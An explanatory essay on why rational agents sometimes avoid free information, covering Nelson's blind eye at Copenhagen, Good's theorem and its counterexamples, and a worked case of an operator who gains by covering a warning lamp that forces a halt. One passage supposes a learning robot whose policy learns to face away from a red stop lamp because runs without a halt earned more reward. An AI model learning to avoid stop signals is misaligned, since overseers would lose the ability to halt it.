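# Why rational agents sometimes avoid signals that would constrain them

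## What does it mean to choose not to perceive a signal?

People often pass up the chance to learn something useful for free. Economists and psychologists call this information avoidance. An agent that pursues its goals competently can sometimes do better without a relevant piece of free information, even though knowing more before acting usually helps. In many of these cases, seeing the information would make the agent stop or hold back. The agent may be a person, a firm, or a machine that selects actions by some rule.

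### Copenhagen, 1801

The best-known example in English comes from the Battle of Copenhagen on 2 April 1801, when Vice-Admiral Horatio Nelson led twelve ships of the line against an anchored Danish fleet. His superior, Admiral Sir Hyde Parker, lay about four miles away with the rest of the British force. Three of Nelson's ships never reached their stations because one could not get round a shoal and two ran aground. Cavendish writes in *Nelson's Victory at Copenhagen* that smoke hid much of the fighting from Parker, but he could see distress signals on the grounded ships and could tell that the Danes were holding out. At about a quarter past one he hoisted signal No. 39, the order to leave off action. In the popular story, Nelson put his telescope to his blind eye, said he really did not see the signal, and went on to win.

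Colonel William Stewart, who was standing near Nelson on the deck of the *Elephant*, left the fullest account, which Alfred Thayer Mahan quotes at length in *The Life of Nelson* (Project Gutenberg). A signal lieutenant reported No. 39 to Nelson, who kept walking. When the lieutenant asked whether to repeat the signal to the other ships, Nelson told him only to acknowledge it, then called after him to make sure that No. 16, the signal for close action, stayed up. After another turn or two on the deck, he explained to Stewart what No. 39 meant and added, "Now damn me if I do." Nelson had already known about the order for several minutes when he remarked that he had a right to be blind sometimes and raised the telescope.

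Historians disagree about how far to trust the story that Nelson put a telescope to his blind eye. Standpoint's *Blind Ambition*, a review of John Sugden's biography of Nelson, describes the sources. Three people who stood near Nelson, including Stewart, gave early accounts that didn't mention the blind eye. A fourth, unnamed informant told Lady Malmesbury that Nelson had said he had only one eye and was keeping it on the enemy. Within five years, a Dr William Ferguson had supplied the line about a right to be blind, and Stewart added the telescope for a biography published in 1809. Sceptics think Stewart took the story from Ferguson and embroidered it, while Sugden thinks Ferguson more likely got it from Stewart. Another biographer, Roger Knight, dismisses the telescope as "a myth", according to Pocock's *The man we love to love* (2005). Royal Museums Greenwich's *Research guide N1 Horatio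 Nelson* uses the word "allegedly". On this evidence, Nelson probably did joke about his eye, but the only witness for the telescope is Stewart, who left it out of his first account.

It is also unclear whether No. 39 was an order at all. Parker's secretary stated that the two admirals had agreed beforehand to treat such a signal as permission to withdraw, in which case it constrained nobody. Mahan finds this hard to believe. Nelson was visibly agitated when the signal went up, he said some hours later that he had fought contrary to orders and might hang for it, and he had not warned his frigates that they could ignore a recall.

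### The parts of the problem

Captain Riou, who commanded the frigates, is a better illustration than Nelson. His squadron was engaging the Trekroner, a heavily armed fort, when he saw signal No. 39. Stewart describes him as grieved at having to retreat and asking, "What will Nelson think of us?" He obeyed anyway, and a raking shot killed him as his ship turned her stern to the fort.

A signal here is an observation whose content depends on the state of the world or on what someone else has decided, as Parker's flags depended on his decision. A signal is constraining if perceiving it leads the agent to stop, limit or change what it was doing. The stopping or limiting behaviour is called the inhibiting response, and it can occur whether or not it serves the agent's current goals. Riou wanted to help beat the Danes, but naval discipline produced a response that conflicted with that goal.

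Neither man decided before the signal arrived to avoid seeing it. Suppose Riou had suspected at noon that Parker might lose his nerve, and had told his signal officer to watch the *Elephant* and never look towards Parker's flagship. That would have been a choice not to perceive, and it would have kept the frigates in the fight. The same instruction on board the *Elephant* would not have affected the fighting, since Nelson was going to carry on anyway. An agent that can see a stop signal and disregard it doesn't need to look away in order to keep going, though it might still like to be able to tell a court martial that it saw nothing.

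### Utility, evidence and policies

Decision theorists measure how well an option serves an agent's goals by its expected utility. They give each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, multiply that number by the outcome's probability, and add the results. For example, suppose a hiker wants to reach a hut before dark. Fording the river is worth 10 to her if the water is low and 0 if it is in flood and she has to turn back. Taking the longer route over a bridge is worth 7 either way. She puts the chance of a flood at one in five, so the ford has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. That is more than the bridge's 7, so she should ford the river.

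Updating on evidence means revising such probabilities after an observation, in proportion to how strongly each possibility predicted it. A gauge near the fork in the path shows red on 90% of flood days and on 10% of days when the water is low. It therefore shows red with probability 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, of which 0.18 comes from floods. The hiker's probability of a flood should rise from 20% to about 69% if she sees red and fall to just under 3% if she sees green. The ford is worth about 9.7 to her after green but only about 3.1 after red, when she takes the bridge.

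The value of information is the agent's expected utility if it perceives a signal before acting, minus its expected utility if it does not. The hiker who looks at the gauge expects 0.26 × 7 + 0.74 × 9.73, or about 9.0, against 8 for the hiker who walks past it, so a glance is worth about 1. Under certain assumptions, free information never has a negative value, a result known as Good's theorem. The red gauge is a constraining signal because it stops her from fording the river, but she still has good reason to look at it, since changing her route serves her own goal. A constraining signal is therefore not always worth avoiding. A hiker could have reason to avoid the gauge if she dreaded red markers so much that seeing one would send her straight home, even with the bridge still open to her.

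Researchers who build learning systems use slightly different vocabulary. At each step, a learning agent receives an observation, takes an action, and gets a reward, which is a number used to measure success in training. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the observation might be a camera image, the reward one point for every second in which the image contains no dirt, and the policy something like "steer towards dark specks". If the policy also halts the motors whenever a red lamp appears in the image, the lamp is a constraining signal and the halt is an inhibiting response. We can use both terms without assuming that the robot wants or fears anything.

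A robot chooses not to perceive the lamp if its policy favours facing away because doing so keeps the lamp out of the image. Such a policy could develop, for instance, if runs without a halt earned more reward in training. A robot that faces away only because the dirt lies in the other corner is not avoiding the lamp.

### Five things that are easy to confuse

**Rational ignorance** is staying uninformed only because the time, effort or money needed to find out outweighs the benefit. The standard example is a voter who gains almost nothing from hours spent studying the candidates, because a single vote almost never decides an election. OpenStax's *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections* quotes the economist Anthony Downs, who concluded in 1957 that for a great many citizens "rational behavior excludes any investment whatever in political information per se". Whether real voters make any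 such calculation is disputed; some may never have noticed how little they know. To test whether an agent's ignorance is of this kind, one can ask whether it would look if finding out took no time, effort or money.

**Information avoidance** is declining information that is available at little or no cost. Two examples from Carnegie Mellon University are a dieter who prefers not to see a dessert's calorie count and a person at high risk of a disease who skips a screening test that could resolve the uncertainty. Price can make real cases harder to classify. A patient who turns down an expensive test may be saving money, avoiding the result, or using the expense as a respectable excuse to avoid it.

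**Strategic ignorance** means avoiding information because knowing it would change what one's later self or other people do. Suppose a man sees a message from a colleague arrive on Friday evening. If he opens it, the colleague will see that he has read it and expect an answer, and he knows that he will probably start on the work. So he leaves it until Monday. He would have these reasons to wait even if the message contained nothing unpleasant.

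**Willful blindness** is the legal term for deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact that one believes is probably true. For example, a buyer who is offered a nearly new bicycle in a car park for a tenth of its price may suspect that it is stolen and deliberately not ask where it came from. Many courts treat such a buyer much as if he had known, though their tests vary. His suspicion distinguishes him from the dieter, who need not believe anything in particular about the dessert. Lawyers sometimes call this state of mind "Nelsonian knowledge", but the name fits poorly because Nelson already knew about the signal, having been told of it twice by a lieutenant.

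**Disregarding a signal** means perceiving it and acting as if one had not, as Nelson did. A driver who hears the seat-belt chime and drives on unbelted does the same. Admiral Graves, further along the line at Copenhagen, disregarded No. 39 more subtly. He passed it on to the other ships but kept the signal for close action flying and did not move.

Some of these labels overlap. Willful blindness is often strategic, since the bicycle buyer is thinking about what a court might later do to him. Rational ignorance is not a form of information avoidance, because getting the information takes effort or money. Disregard isn't either, because the agent already has the information.

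### Deliberate ignorance as a field of study

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel have done much to bring these cases together as a single subject, which they call deliberate ignorance. They define it as "the conscious individual or collective choice not to seek or use information", and they are most interested in cases where the information would be easy to obtain and potentially quite useful. They sort the cases by what the ignorance does for those who choose it, such as improving performance or keeping a decision impartial. The volume they edited, *Deliberate Ignorance: Choosing Not to Know*, brings together several disciplines. Max Planck Society's *Deliberate ignorance* mentions medical ethicists who study diagnoses, economists who study wage transparency, historians who study how societies deal with their past, and computer scientists who want to keep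 discriminatory stereotypes out of algorithms.

The definition is so broad that it is sometimes unclear whether a case counts, as Kornhauser shows in *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*. His paradigm case is a woman whose relative has Huntington's disease and who decides not to find out whether she carries the gene. Everyone would call her deliberately ignorant. But a student who fills her timetable with psychology and economics also ends up not knowing physics, and it is unclear whether she chose not to know it. Kornhauser distinguishes a direct decision not to know a fact from an indirect one, in which a person decides to learn something else instead. He also points out that how common deliberate ignorance is, and whether it is rational, depend on what "deliberate" means. If it requires a reasoned decision, there will be very few cases, and those will tend to be rational for the individual.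 If a bare intention is enough, there will be many more, and they may not be rational.

Hertwig and Engel's phrase "seek or use" also covers both not looking at a signal and disregarding it. These are very different for an agent facing a constraining signal, because it cannot always disregard what it has perceived. Judges tell jurors to disregard inadmissible testimony they have already heard. Medical researchers instead run double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving the drug. Kornhauser attributes this practice largely to evidence that people who consciously try to ignore information do not fully filter out its effects. Some orchestras have moved to blind auditions for a similar reason. An agent that cannot count on itself to disregard what it has perceived can dependably keep a signal from influencing its conduct only by not perceiving it.

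### How perceiving can cost an agent

When looking itself is free, any cost has to come from what follows once the agent has perceived the signal. There are four routes:

1. Perceiving the signal changes the agent's own later conduct.
2. It changes what other people or agents do.
3. It attaches duties or penalties to the agent.
4. It enters the agent's objective directly.

The last of these is the least familiar from textbook decision theory, which commonly treats information as a means to an end. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews a growing body of work in which information itself makes people better or worse off, so they may avoid it even when it is useful, free and of no strategic importance. The robot vacuum cleaner is a mechanical counterpart with an observation-based objective, meaning that its reward depends on what the camera shows and not on the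 state of the floor.

A single signal can work through all four routes. If the man had opened Friday evening's message, it might have prompted him to start working, led the sender to expect a reply, made him answerable under his firm's rules for whatever it reported, and spoiled his dinner.

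## Why is free information normally worth having, and when does that fail?

Good's theorem generalises the case of the hiker and the river gauge. An agent that maximises expected utility and updates correctly never expects to do worse by taking in free information before it acts, and it expects to do better whenever the information might change its choice. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in a short 1967 note, in answer to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should make new observations. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) credits Janina Hosiasson with an earlier proof, in a 1931 paper. *The Value of Knowledge* (Skyrms, 1990) describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s on which Frank Ramsey sketched a version.

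### The proof, worked with a warning lamp

Suppose a workshop operator can run a job on a machine or halt it. Running the job earns 10 if it is sound and loses 20 if it is faulty, and 20% of jobs are faulty. Halting earns nothing. An operator who runs the job without knowing whether it is sound expects to earn 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so running is better than halting.

The machine also has a warning lamp, which lights for every faulty job and a quarter of the sound ones. Faulty jobs and false alarms each make up 20% of all jobs, so if the lamp is lit, the job is as likely to be faulty as sound, and running it is worth −5. If the lamp stays dark, the job is certainly sound.

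| | Lamp lit (40%) | Lamp dark (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | −5 | 10 | 4 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain the theorem with a table of this kind. An operator who doesn't look has to pick one row, so she can expect at most 4 on average. An operator who looks can pick the better entry in each column, halting when the lamp is lit and running when it is dark, which is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6. The value of information is therefore 2.

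The general proof works the same way. P(e) is the probability of a reading e, and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of an act a after the agent has seen e.

1. Let a* be the act that the agent would choose without looking. Its expected utility is the average of what it is worth after each reading: EU(a*) = Σ P(e) EU(a* | e).
2. After any reading, a* is still available. The best act at that point is therefore worth at least as much as a*: max EU(a | e) ≥ EU(a* | e).
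3. Averaging over the readings gives Σ P(e) max EU(a | e) ≥ EU(a*).

The left side of the last line is the value of looking before acting, and the right side is the value of acting without looking. They are equal only if a* is a best choice after every reading the agent might get.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. An informed agent can always make the choice it would have made uninformed, so being free to respond to the reading cannot hurt it. Many of the exceptions philosophers have found are cases in which the agent, after looking, will no longer make that choice.

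The theorem applies to expected payoffs, so a particular reading can still leave the operator worse off. One job in five is sound but lights the lamp, and if she halts it, she loses the 10 she would have earned without the lamp.

### Better and worse lamps

Good compared looking with not looking. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell had already compared one signal with another, using an idea now called garbling. One signal is a garbling of another if you could produce it from the other by adding noise unrelated to the state of the world. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye gives the example of a teacher who writes down an exam date and a pupil with poor eyesight who copies it. The copy can't be more informative about the date than the original.

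Blackwell showed that one signal is a garbling of another exactly when every agent, whatever its goals and prior beliefs, does at least as well with the ungarbled one. Suppose the lamp has a loose contact and stays dark a quarter of the times it should light. Looking first is then worth 5.5, less than 6 but still more than the 4 from running without looking. Good's theorem covers the extreme case, in which the garbled signal is pure noise and looking at it is the same as not looking.

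Some pairs of signals have no ranking of this kind. A second lamp might never light for a sound job but light for only half of the faulty ones. If a faulty job loses 40, looking at the original lamp is worth 6 and looking at the second is worth 4. If a faulty job loses only 10, the original is worth 6 and the second is worth 7.

Ye explains the value of a better signal by the plans it makes possible. Without a lamp, the operator can only halt sound and faulty jobs at the same rate. With the original lamp, she can halt every faulty job and still run three-quarters of the sound ones. She can also still treat all jobs alike, so the lamp adds options without removing any.

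### What the proof takes for granted

The proof needs six assumptions about the agent's situation:

- **Looking costs nothing.** The operator should still look at any price below 2. Above that price she does better to run blind, which is rational ignorance.
- **The agent's own goals choose the response.** Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act available. A response that a rule or a reflex imposes on the agent also breaks this assumption.
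- **Nobody else reacts to the agent's having looked.** Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that such reactions can leave people worse off.
- **Beliefs carry no utility of their own.** Bradley and Steele describe someone choosing between a walk and *Murder on the Orient Express* when a friend offers to reveal the murderer. They conclude that this information isn't free in Good's sense, because it changes what reading the book is worth.
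- **The agent will update correctly, and knows that it will.** Skyrms's counterexample is a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows.
- **Looking does not alter the state of the world.** In an Abbott and Costello film that Skyrms recalls, Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. He is sure that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check.

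*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) gives a shorter, more technical list of conditions: the state must be independent of the agent's acts, the agent must be consistent over time, and its probabilities must be mathematically well behaved.

Correct updating can include updating on uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in poor light that makes a proposition more probable without making it certain. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds in this case, and *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends it to another way of updating on such evidence. Skyrms requires the agent to trust its future beliefs. On the supposition that it will later give a proposition a probability of 30%, it should give that proposition 30% now. Ulysses does not trust his future beliefs. He expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe, but he thinks they will be just as dangerous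 when he is convinced. It is therefore sensible for him to block the song, and to have himself tied up in case the blocking fails.

Decision theory can explain Ulysses and the reader of detective stories without revision, because one of the six conditions fails in each case. The dispute is about agents who seem to meet all six but should still, according to some theory of rational choice, refuse free information.

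### Evidence that overlaps

The lamp's readings form a partition, meaning every possible state of the world falls under exactly one of them. The job either lights the lamp or doesn't, and the operator can tell which. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* (2017) that much ordinary perception may not work like this.

One example, adapted from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, involves a clock with no markings and a single hand that points in one of 60 directions. A glance reliably narrows the direction to the true position and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, the viewer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Before looking, she can buy a bet that the position is odd or a bet that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so she should buy neither.

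Suppose she looks first and the hand is at 53. Two of the three positions she can't rule out are even, so she becomes 67% confident that the position is even and buys the bet on even, which loses. If the hand is at an even position, she buys the bet on odd, and that loses too. She will lose 60 cents wherever the hand is, and she can work this out before she looks.

She can't correct for this afterwards, because the possible pieces of evidence overlap and she can't be sure which one she has. Only a hand at 53 produces the evidence "52, 53 or 54", so she could infer the exact position if she knew that this was her evidence. But a glance is too blurry for her to know that. For all she can tell, the hand is at 52 and her evidence is "51, 52 or 53".

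The theorem can hold even when the agent's possible pieces of evidence overlap. Das's *Externalism and the Value of Information* explains a weaker condition due to the economist John Geanakoplos. Roughly, free evidence keeps its value if, whenever two pieces of evidence the agent might receive are compatible, one entails the other. Suppose you are 99% sure that a wall is red. If it is red, looking will make you certain. If it is white under a red light, looking will leave you at 99%. Someone offers you a gamble that wins $100 if the wall is red and loses $10,000 if it isn't. Without looking, you should decline. If you look, you will accept when the wall is red and decline when it is white, so looking still helps.

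The problem returns when two senses can fail independently. In another of Das's cases, the wall may also be sandalwood, or ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it, again with probabilities of 99% and 1%. The gamble now wins $100 if the wall is both red and sandalwood and loses $5,000 otherwise. If exactly one appearance is false, you become certain of the feature you perceive correctly and remain 99% sure of the other, so you accept the gamble and lose. Declining without looking has an expected value of $0, while looking first has an expected value of about −$1.

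Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong in these cases. One objection to the clock case is that people can always tell what their evidence is, so Ahmed and Salow must have misdescribed the case. They reply that this is a contentious claim about perception, and that a principle that depends on it is not a platitude. Another objection is that a viewer would put most of her confidence in the middle position, and they concede that this could make looking worthwhile. With suitably priced bets, the problem arises only if she gives each neighbouring position a probability of more than a quarter. Das sees a conflict between the value of free information and the view that our evidence includes facts about the external world, and he doubts that limiting evidence to facts about our own minds would clearly resolve it.

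A viewer has a reason to avoid looking at the clock, but only if she will act on her belief after the glance even though she knows it will mislead her. If she could look and still decline both bets, looking would do her no harm.

### Boxes and predictors

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A good predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

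Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how good an outcome you should expect, given that you do it. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it contains the million, so they take only that box. Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it causes. Your choice can't change what is already in the box, so they take both and gain the extra $1,000.

Skyrms adds an offer to look inside the opaque box before choosing, and supposes that the predictor is just as accurate about people who get this offer. An evidential agent knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes, since that is worth $1,000 more whatever she sees. But being someone who takes both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking only the opaque box without looking is worth $900,000 to her, and looking is worth $101,000. She should therefore pay a great deal not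 to look. A causal agent would take both boxes anyway, so she has no reason to refuse the offer.

Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory in its most general form and fails for evidential theory. He already regards the evidential advice in Newcomb's problem as anomalous, so on his view the refusal to look counts against the theory. An evidential theorist can answer that people who refuse mostly get the million.

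Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, thinks free information can also fail to be worth having for causal decision theorists. In one of his cases, you choose between a black box and a white box, and you may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If a reliable predictor expected you to look, she put $1 in the black box. If she expected you not to, she put $2 in the white box. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box and expect $1. If you look, you become confident that she predicted it, so you take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by your original probabilities.

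In another of his cases, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would choose without any information, and has put $1 in that box. A friend offers you a note saying which box has the money, and you are 90% sure it is right. You are certain to get the dollar if you don't read the note, but if you do, you will follow it and your expected winnings will be 90 cents.

Schwarz also finds a fault in the proof itself. It calculates the value of looking by weighting each reading by the agent's present probabilities, as in step 3 above. An evidential agent who is sure that she will leave the lid closed and take one box is almost sure that the million is there, so the formula makes looking worth nearly $1,001,000 to her. This is clearly wrong, because people who look and then take both boxes mostly find nothing. Schwarz repairs the proof by adding conditions. One is that the agent's choices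 must not affect how probable the readings are. Another is, roughly, that if something is true, an act must be worth the same whether or not the agent knows it.

Schwarz holds that avoidance is rational for causal agents in both of his box cases. The window case supports this less than it first appears to, because the causal agent calculates beforehand that looking out and still taking the white box is also worth $1. She loses by looking only because she will then change her mind, as the viewer of the clock does. The note is a harder case because, to ignore it, a reader must be able to tell which box she would have taken without it.

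### Caution about risk

Good assumed that the agent maximises expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed an alternative for people who give extra weight to bad outcomes. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, set out how it works. The agent starts with the worst outcome that an option could have, then adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. For outcomes with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, the value of the option is

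u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(P(at least uₙ)) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, because it weights improvements by less than their probability.

Such an agent would still look at the warning lamp, because she expects 3.6 with it and gets nothing without it. Running the job without the lamp is worth −0.8 to her, so she would halt every job.

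She behaves differently with one of Campbell-Moore and Salow's lotteries, which has 100 tickets. She holds one ticket without knowing its number, and she can choose a safe prize list, which pays $1,000 on every ticket, or a risky one, which pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. If she values money in proportion to its amount, the safe list is worth 1,000 to her and the risky list is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 990.1, so she prefers the safe list.

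Now someone offers to tell her whether her ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, she will switch to the risky list, which then has ten chances in eleven of paying $2,000 and is worth about 1,653 to her. If it isn't, both lists pay $1,000. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing the risky list, which she currently thinks is worse, so she would pay almost $10 not to be told.

Buchak explains this by pointing out that useful evidence can also mislead. If the agent holds ticket 1, hearing that it is among the first eleven costs her $1,000. For someone who maximises expected utility, the possible gains always outweigh this risk, but for a cautious agent they may not. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak concludes that looking for more evidence is sometimes not a rational way to pursue one's goals.

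Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that this kind of evidence avoidance can arise under any theory that violates the sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on outcomes they have in common. According to Ye, Wakker and Rachael Briggs consider this a serious flaw in such theories. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew have both argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that their arguments fail and that her cautious agents are rational too, while Ahmed and Salow take no side.

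Buchak suggested that refusing free evidence may serve someone's goals and still be a fault in them as an inquirer. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue instead that if the kind of risk avoidance Buchak defends is rational, avoiding evidence can be the right policy even for someone who only wants accurate beliefs. They leave open whether to accept that conclusion or reject this kind of risk avoidance.

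### Beliefs without exact probabilities

An agent may have too little evidence to settle on one probability. Some philosophers represent such an agent's beliefs with a set of probabilities, and Bradley and Steele ask how this affects Good's theorem.

In their example, two urns, X and Y, hold 10 marbles each. Ten of the 20 marbles are black and ten are white, but you don't know how the colours are divided between the urns. Someone flips a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. You can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Since half of all the marbles are black and each urn is equally likely, the probability of black is 50%, and the bet has an expected value of 1.

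Suppose you can first learn which urn the coin picked. If it picked X, your probability of black now depends on the proportion of black marbles in X, which could be anything from none to all. That probability widens from 50% to the whole range from 0% to 100%, and the value of the bet widens from 1 to anything between −1 and 3. The same happens if the coin picked Y. This effect is called dilation.

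What you should do next depends on your rule for making decisions with a range of probabilities. One proposal is to choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. After learning which urn it was, you would refuse the bet, because its lowest expected utility is −1 and the expected utility of refusing is 0. You can foresee this, so you would give up any amount of utility below 1 to avoid learning which urn it was.

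Bradley and Steele compare such an agent to a committee whose members each have exact probabilities. Good's theorem applies to each member, so each would want to learn which urn it is if she alone were deciding whether to bet. But they will decide together, and they know the committee's rule will lead it to refuse the bet. They can therefore all agree to pay not to learn which urn it is.

Bradley and Steele blame the decision rule. They defend a more permissive one, which rules out an option only if another is better according to every probability in the set. Under that rule, the agent may learn the urn or pay to avoid learning it, but it never has to avoid it. They argue that no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs does better, and they accept that avoidance is sometimes permissible. Other theorists would rather give up imprecise beliefs, a step Bradley and Steele regard as a last resort.

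### Making the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's theorem with a principle they call Conditionality, which says that a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so at no cost. The agent may make its act depend on the answer in any way, including doing the same thing whatever the answer is, so it keeps all its original options.

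Conditionality doesn't require the agent to learn anything. The operator could wire the lamp to the power switch so that the machine stops whenever the lamp lights, and she would get the full 6 without looking. The cautious ticket-holder could tell someone to give her the safe prizes whichever tickets are in play. On Ahmed and Salow's account, looking before acting is good advice only when it gives the agent the dependence she wants. The viewer of the clock gets the opposite dependence, since her bet follows the position of the hand in the wrong way.

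Ye thinks that Conditionality is on the right track but too weak. An agent that acts at once already makes its act depend, trivially, on a question whose answer it knows, such as whether a double-headed coin would land heads, so Conditionality gives it no reason to wait for free evidence. Ye's own principle is that a more informative signal is always preferable if it is free and the agent is certain to follow whichever available plan looked best beforehand. This principle turns the copying step of Good's proof into an explicit condition.

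The principle applies to the clock case, since the viewer can plan to look and decline both bets. She might even profit. In Ye's version, the clock has four positions and the viewer correctly identifies what she learned from her glance 80% of the time. On average, she loses 40 cents if she follows her impression and gains 20 cents if she bets against it.

Philosophers disagree about whether rational agents can be expected to keep to such plans. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier thought agents should be resolute, meaning that they should carry out the plan they judged best at the start. Patrick Maher and Teddy Seidenfeld hold that an agent should predict what it will prefer later and treat that as a fixed fact about its situation. Those who hold this view object that resolute agents must sometimes act against their own current preferences. Ye takes no position and says only that evidence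 is valuable to an agent certain it will be resolute. The operator who has wired the lamp to the switch has less need to settle the question, because the machine will stop regardless of what she prefers by then.

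## When does an agent gain by not seeing what would make it stop?

Good's proof relies on an informed agent being able to make the choice it would have made uninformed, which not every agent can do. Golman and colleagues mention a man about to give an important speech who avoids watching a video of his last one because it might wreck his confidence. He would lose nothing by watching it if he could still speak as well afterward, but he can't count on that. When an agent's response to a signal is fixed in advance rather than chosen to serve its current goals, the value of looking can be negative.

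### A lamp that forces a halt

Suppose two things change for the workshop operator. Years of drill now make her halt the machine whenever she sees the lamp lit, whatever she thinks of the job. A faulty job now costs her only 2 instead of 20, because an insurer covers the rest. She still earns 10 from a sound job.

If she runs the job without looking, her expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6. If she looks, she halts the 40% of jobs that light the lamp and runs the 60% that leave it dark, all of which are sound, so her expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Looking lowers her expected payoff by 1.6, so she would pay up to that much for a cover over the lamp.

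To put this generally, let f(e) be the response that a reading e triggers. The value of looking is the agent's expected utility under the fixed response, minus the best expected utility it can get uninformed:

V(fixed) = Σ P(e) EU(f(e) | e) − max EU(a)

Good's version has the best act after each reading where this one has f(e), which is why his can't be negative. Subtracting one version from the other gives

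V(fixed) = V(free) − Σ P(e) [max EU(a | e) − EU(f(e) | e)].

The square bracket is the agent's loss, by its own valuation, from making the triggered response instead of the best one. The agent gains by avoiding the signal when this loss, averaged over the readings, is greater than what the signal would be worth if the agent could respond freely. For the operator, running a job after the lamp has lit is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4 and halting is worth nothing, so the average loss is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If she could respond freely, the lamp would be worth nothing to her, since she would run every job anyway.

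Her attitude to the lamp depends on how much of the loss from a fault falls on her:

| Her own loss from a fault | Running blind | Looking, with forced halt | Looking, free to respond | Value of running once the lamp is lit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 | 6 | 7.6 | 4 |
| 6 | 6.8 | 6 | 6.8 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 6 | 6 | −5 |

She gains by covering the lamp exactly when her own loss is below 10, which is also when she would want to continue after seeing the lamp lit. The two thresholds coincide because she runs the job when the lamp is dark whether or not she has looked. Looking changes only what happens to the jobs that light the lamp, so it leaves her worse off if and only if she would benefit from running those jobs.

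Between 2 and 10, the operator would be indifferent to looking if she could respond freely, so the forced halt is her only reason to avoid the lamp. That reason doesn't depend on the total damage. If faults still do 20 worth of harm, 18 of it to the insurer, she and the insurer together get 6 if she looks and 4 if she doesn't.

### A later self that gives in

Drill is only one way an agent's response can become independent of its present goals. Economists have paid more attention to time inconsistency, in which an agent wants its later self to do one thing but can predict that the later self will want something else. They often model this as a game between one person's selves at different dates.

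Suppose a woman will be offered a treat tomorrow. Eating it gives her immediate pleasure worth 6 and later harm worth either 8 or 20, with equal probability. Today she weighs the pleasure and the harm equally because both lie in the future, so she wants to refuse the treat whichever figure is right. Tomorrow the pleasure will be immediate, and she will give the later harm only half weight.

If she doesn't know the figure, she will expect a harm of 14, count it as 7, and abstain. If she learns it is 20, she will count it as 10 and also abstain. But if she learns it is 8, she will count it as 4 and eat the treat, which leaves her 2 worse off as she judges it today. Finding out is therefore worth 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0 = −1 to her today.

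Today's self and tomorrow's self disagree only about harms between 6 and 12, which today's self wants to avoid and tomorrow's self would accept in order to eat the treat. Both would accept a harm below 6 and refuse one above 12. If the harm could be either 8 or 20, staying uninformed helps because she abstains when she doesn't know which it is, but would eat if she learned it was 8. If it could be either 5 or 20, she would still abstain uninformed, but she would gain by finding out, because both selves would want to eat if the harm were 5.

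This explanation is incomplete because tomorrow's self would want to know the figure. By her reckoning, there is an even chance of a treat worth 6 − 4 = 2, so she will look if the answer is still free. Today's self can prevent this by putting the answer out of reach. Tomorrow's self may also choose not to look if the treat comes back day after day. A self who looks gains 1 on average from her own treat, but she also informs every later self. If the harm turns out to be 8, she loses 1 by her own reckoning each later day that a self eats, which is an average loss of 0.5 per later day. With more than two such days ahead, she does better not to look, provided she expects the later selves not to look either.

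*Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) analyses a repeated problem of this kind. The agent decides whether to consume something that affects its future welfare to an unknown extent. It can learn more by free sampling, but it can't bind its later selves to abstain or to stay ignorant. The paper shows that equilibria can exist in which each self stops learning at certain beliefs. It also shows that every such equilibrium is strictly better for all the selves than the one in which they learn everything, so no self has to impose ignorance on the others.

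In the treat example, ignorance restrains the later self, because learning that the harm is only 8 would lead her to drop a caution that the earlier self wants to preserve. In the lamp example, ignorance frees the operator to carry on. A diner's refusal to see a calorie count could be for either reason, depending on whether she expects the number to tempt her or to stop her. The same formula covers both cases, because it depends only on whether the agent, when deciding whether to look, disagrees with the choice that will follow.

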